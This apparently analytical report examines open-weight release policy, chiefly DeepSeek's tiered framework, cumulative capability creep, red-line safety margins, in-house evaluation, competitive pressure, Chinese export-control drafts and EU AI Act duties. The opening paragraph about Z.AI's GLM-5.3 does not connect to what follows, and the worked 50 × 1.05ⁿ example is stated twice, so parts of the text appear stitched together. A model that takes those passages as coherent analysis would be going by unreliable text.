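Releasing a model in stages lets the developer change its mind, because every stage before the last is reversible. A few hundred outside users may find problems that the developer's own testers missed, but the benefit depends on whether the company would stop if they did. GLM-5.3's staged release ended in full publication. Z.AI helped write the framework that presents this release as an example, so an outsider's account of what the partners found and what Z.AI changed as a result would be useful.

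Once a staged release reaches its last stage, it is safer than any other release only to the extent that the developer and defenders fixed problems along the way. Some developers may prefer to stop at an earlier stage. Researchers and auditors can do much of their work with controlled access, and Tse and colleagues argue that this preserves many of the benefits of openness. It preserves fewer of them for a hospital that wants to run a model offline or a start-up that cannot get approved.

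Tse and colleagues cite *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the American developer Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026, in support of gradual release, which lets developers and defenders watch how people adopt a model at each stage. Tse and colleagues also cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as a developer's acknowledgement that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. This is a good reason to do as much monitoring as possible before the final stage of release.

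### How small steps add up

Tse and colleagues warn that if a rule compares each new model with the best existing one, small increases in risk can compound into a large one over several releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

Say the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and each new record-holder beats the last by 5 per cent. After n such releases the best open model scores

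50 × 1.05ⁿ

Suppose the best downloadable model scores 50 on a test of dangerous capabilities, and each new release raises the record by 5%. The first release scores 52.5, which hardly anyone would call a new danger. The fifteenth scores about 104, more than twice the original score. Five companies that each set three records a year would reach that score in twelve months, and each could truthfully say that its models were only slightly better than what people could already download.

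DeepSeek's L2 models cause this climb. Every L2 release raises the level below which the next model counts as L1, while the upper limit of L2 rises with the closed models. The L1 models cannot cause it, because each is weaker than one already public.

A competitor's release can also move a model into a lower tier. A model that scores 62 when the best open model scores 60 is L2, and needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 65, the same weights are L1 and need neither. This has some logic, because the added risk of publishing the 62-point model has fallen, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

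A fixed red line can stop scores from rising with each release. If the line is 100, the fourteenth release, which scores 99, is the last one allowed. If the developer also requires a safety margin of 20 points, the limit drops to 80, so the ninth release passes at 77.6 and the tenth fails at 81.4.

This works only if the scores are accurate. If the tests bring out only three quarters of what an attacker could get from the model, the ninth release's true score is 77.6 / 0.75, or about 103, which is over the red line even though the release passed with a seemingly safe margin. The margin has to be larger than the likely error in the tests, and that error is large for open weights because testers can't try every modification.

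A red line also does not limit the total harm from models that stay below it. Ten models that each make fraud a little easier could together do more damage than one that crosses a line. According to 程, DeepSeek records the severity of each risk, its likelihood, the uncertainty and where it comes from, the marginal contribution and the cumulative contribution. The cumulative contribution is relevant here, but recording it does not stop a release unless somebody has decided what total is too high.

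Tse and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. But a single developer can review only its own decisions, and the trend results from every developer's decisions. The red-line analysis is therefore a partial answer. It can keep DeepSeek from making the release that crosses the line, provided it measures the distance to the line correctly and covers every model, including those in L1.

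### Marking their own work

DeepSeek writes the tests, judges the results and decides whether to publish, but it separates these jobs within the company. According to ChinaTechNews, the teams that evaluate a model must be independent of the teams that manage its release, and the ethics committee must approve any L2 or L3 model before DeepSeek publishes its weights.

This is better than leaving the decision to the people who built the model. But the evaluators and the release managers work for the same company, and the committee includes staff from the model, product and operations teams, who presumably want the product released. Its outside experts attend only when the company thinks it necessary.

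DeepSeek can cite Concordia AI's assessment of V4-Pro as evidence that it will accept outside scrutiny. DeepSeek paid for the work but could not change the findings, some of which were embarrassing. The main weakness is that Concordia AI, which tested the model, also helped to write the red lines in Framework 2.0 and wrote the open-weight framework with one of DeepSeek's competitors. This isn't evidence of bias, but a second tester with different ideas about what to look for would make a favourable result more convincing.

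Tse and colleagues would require a third-party audit and the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. They would also give auditors full access to the weights and internal states, which V4-Pro's testers did not have.

A related objection is that DeepSeek will record the safety margin of an L3 model internally and has not promised to publish the full analysis. Outsiders will learn that a margin exists, but perhaps not how large it is or who estimated it. There is a decent argument for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model came close to helping with a biological weapon would interest people who want to build one, and they would be able to download the model. This doesn't justify withholding everything, since a company could publish the size of the margin, the kinds of attack it tried and the main uncertainties without explaining how to build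 a weapon.

DeepSeek plans to publish more than it used to. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, with no details of its scope or timing. Experts attributed Chinese companies' discretion to the caution of the authorities in Beijing. Under DeepSeek's new policy, each model card will state which risk areas the company assessed, which would at least let readers see when it had skipped one. The card will also summarise the results, including any outside tests, and give the reasons for the release.

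程 asks how anyone will quantify the safety margin, and whether DeepSeek will keep testing models without guardrails. The first question is harder because a red line describes an outcome in the world, while a test produces a score. Someone has to judge how many more points a model would need on a hacking exam before it could be used to attack a hospital, and there is no established method for doing so.

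### If rivals release anyway

A developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose users and prevent little harm if a competitor publishes one just as good a month later. For similar reasons, 刘 doubts whether companies will keep their self-imposed promises once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

DeepSeek's tiers partly address the problem of competing releases, because the company can publish a model under ordinary procedures once a rival has released a stronger one. The company is only promising not to be the first to release a dangerous model, which makes the promise easier to keep but also less valuable.

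Other Chinese developers are at least moving in the same direction. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' hacking ability so that open release is less risky, and Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the main developers of open-weight models all take some care, none loses much by it. But the arrangement is informal, and a single company could undo much of the benefit by ignoring it.

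Closed developers' actions will also affect DeepSeek's decisions. Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January to work on safeguards. If the best closed models improve more slowly while DeepSeek keeps its pace, the gap between O and F will narrow and more of DeepSeek's models will reach L3. This would make the policy stricter even if its text stayed the same.

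Outsiders may find it hard to tell why DeepSeek has held back a particular model. Keeping its best model closed is a safety measure, but also a commercial strategy, because a company can charge for access to a model that exists only on its own servers. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights and does not regard openness itself as the risk. A published analysis would help to show whether the decision was commercial or about safety, but the company has not promised one.

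### What the law requires

Export controls could restrict all Chinese developers at once. If the October 2026 draft takes effect, DeepSeek will need a government permit as well as its own approval before foreigners can download a controlled model. Any Chinese rival that wants to publish first will need the same permit. Foreign developers would be unaffected.

The permit system and DeepSeek's tiers may not stop the same models. The draft reportedly targets the highest-ranked models, while DeepSeek assesses each danger separately, regardless of overall rank. If a company carefully kept dangerous knowledge out of a top-ranked model, the model could be in L1 in every area and still need a permit. The draft's separate controls on technology for writing malicious code and finding vulnerabilities match the tiers better.

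In Europe the duties depend on whether a model poses systemic risk. The EU's AI Act excuses developers of freely licensed models from some documentation, but not if the model is in that category. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses 104 billion parameters for each token, as Kimi K3 does, would pass that mark after

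10²⁵ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³

or about 16 trillion tokens. That is around half of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, so the largest open models can easily qualify.

Tse and colleagues list the duties that then apply under the EU's code of practice: evaluating the model, testing it against attack, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. The first two suit open weights well enough because a developer can do them before release. Tracking incidents is harder when a company can't see who is using its model, and the company will mostly learn of incidents from the news, researchers or people who write to it. Cybersecurity protects the weights from theft only until the company releases them.

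Someone who modifies a model can take over the developer's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Removing a model's refusals plainly changes the risk, but it can take about a millionth of the original training computation, which would be far below the threshold.

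ChinaTechNews expects that organisations subject to the AI Act may have to run their own safety tests before using a DeepSeek model for high-risk purposes, because they may not have access to DeepSeek's own analysis. According to Tse and colleagues, it is still unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open model and uses it to cause harm.
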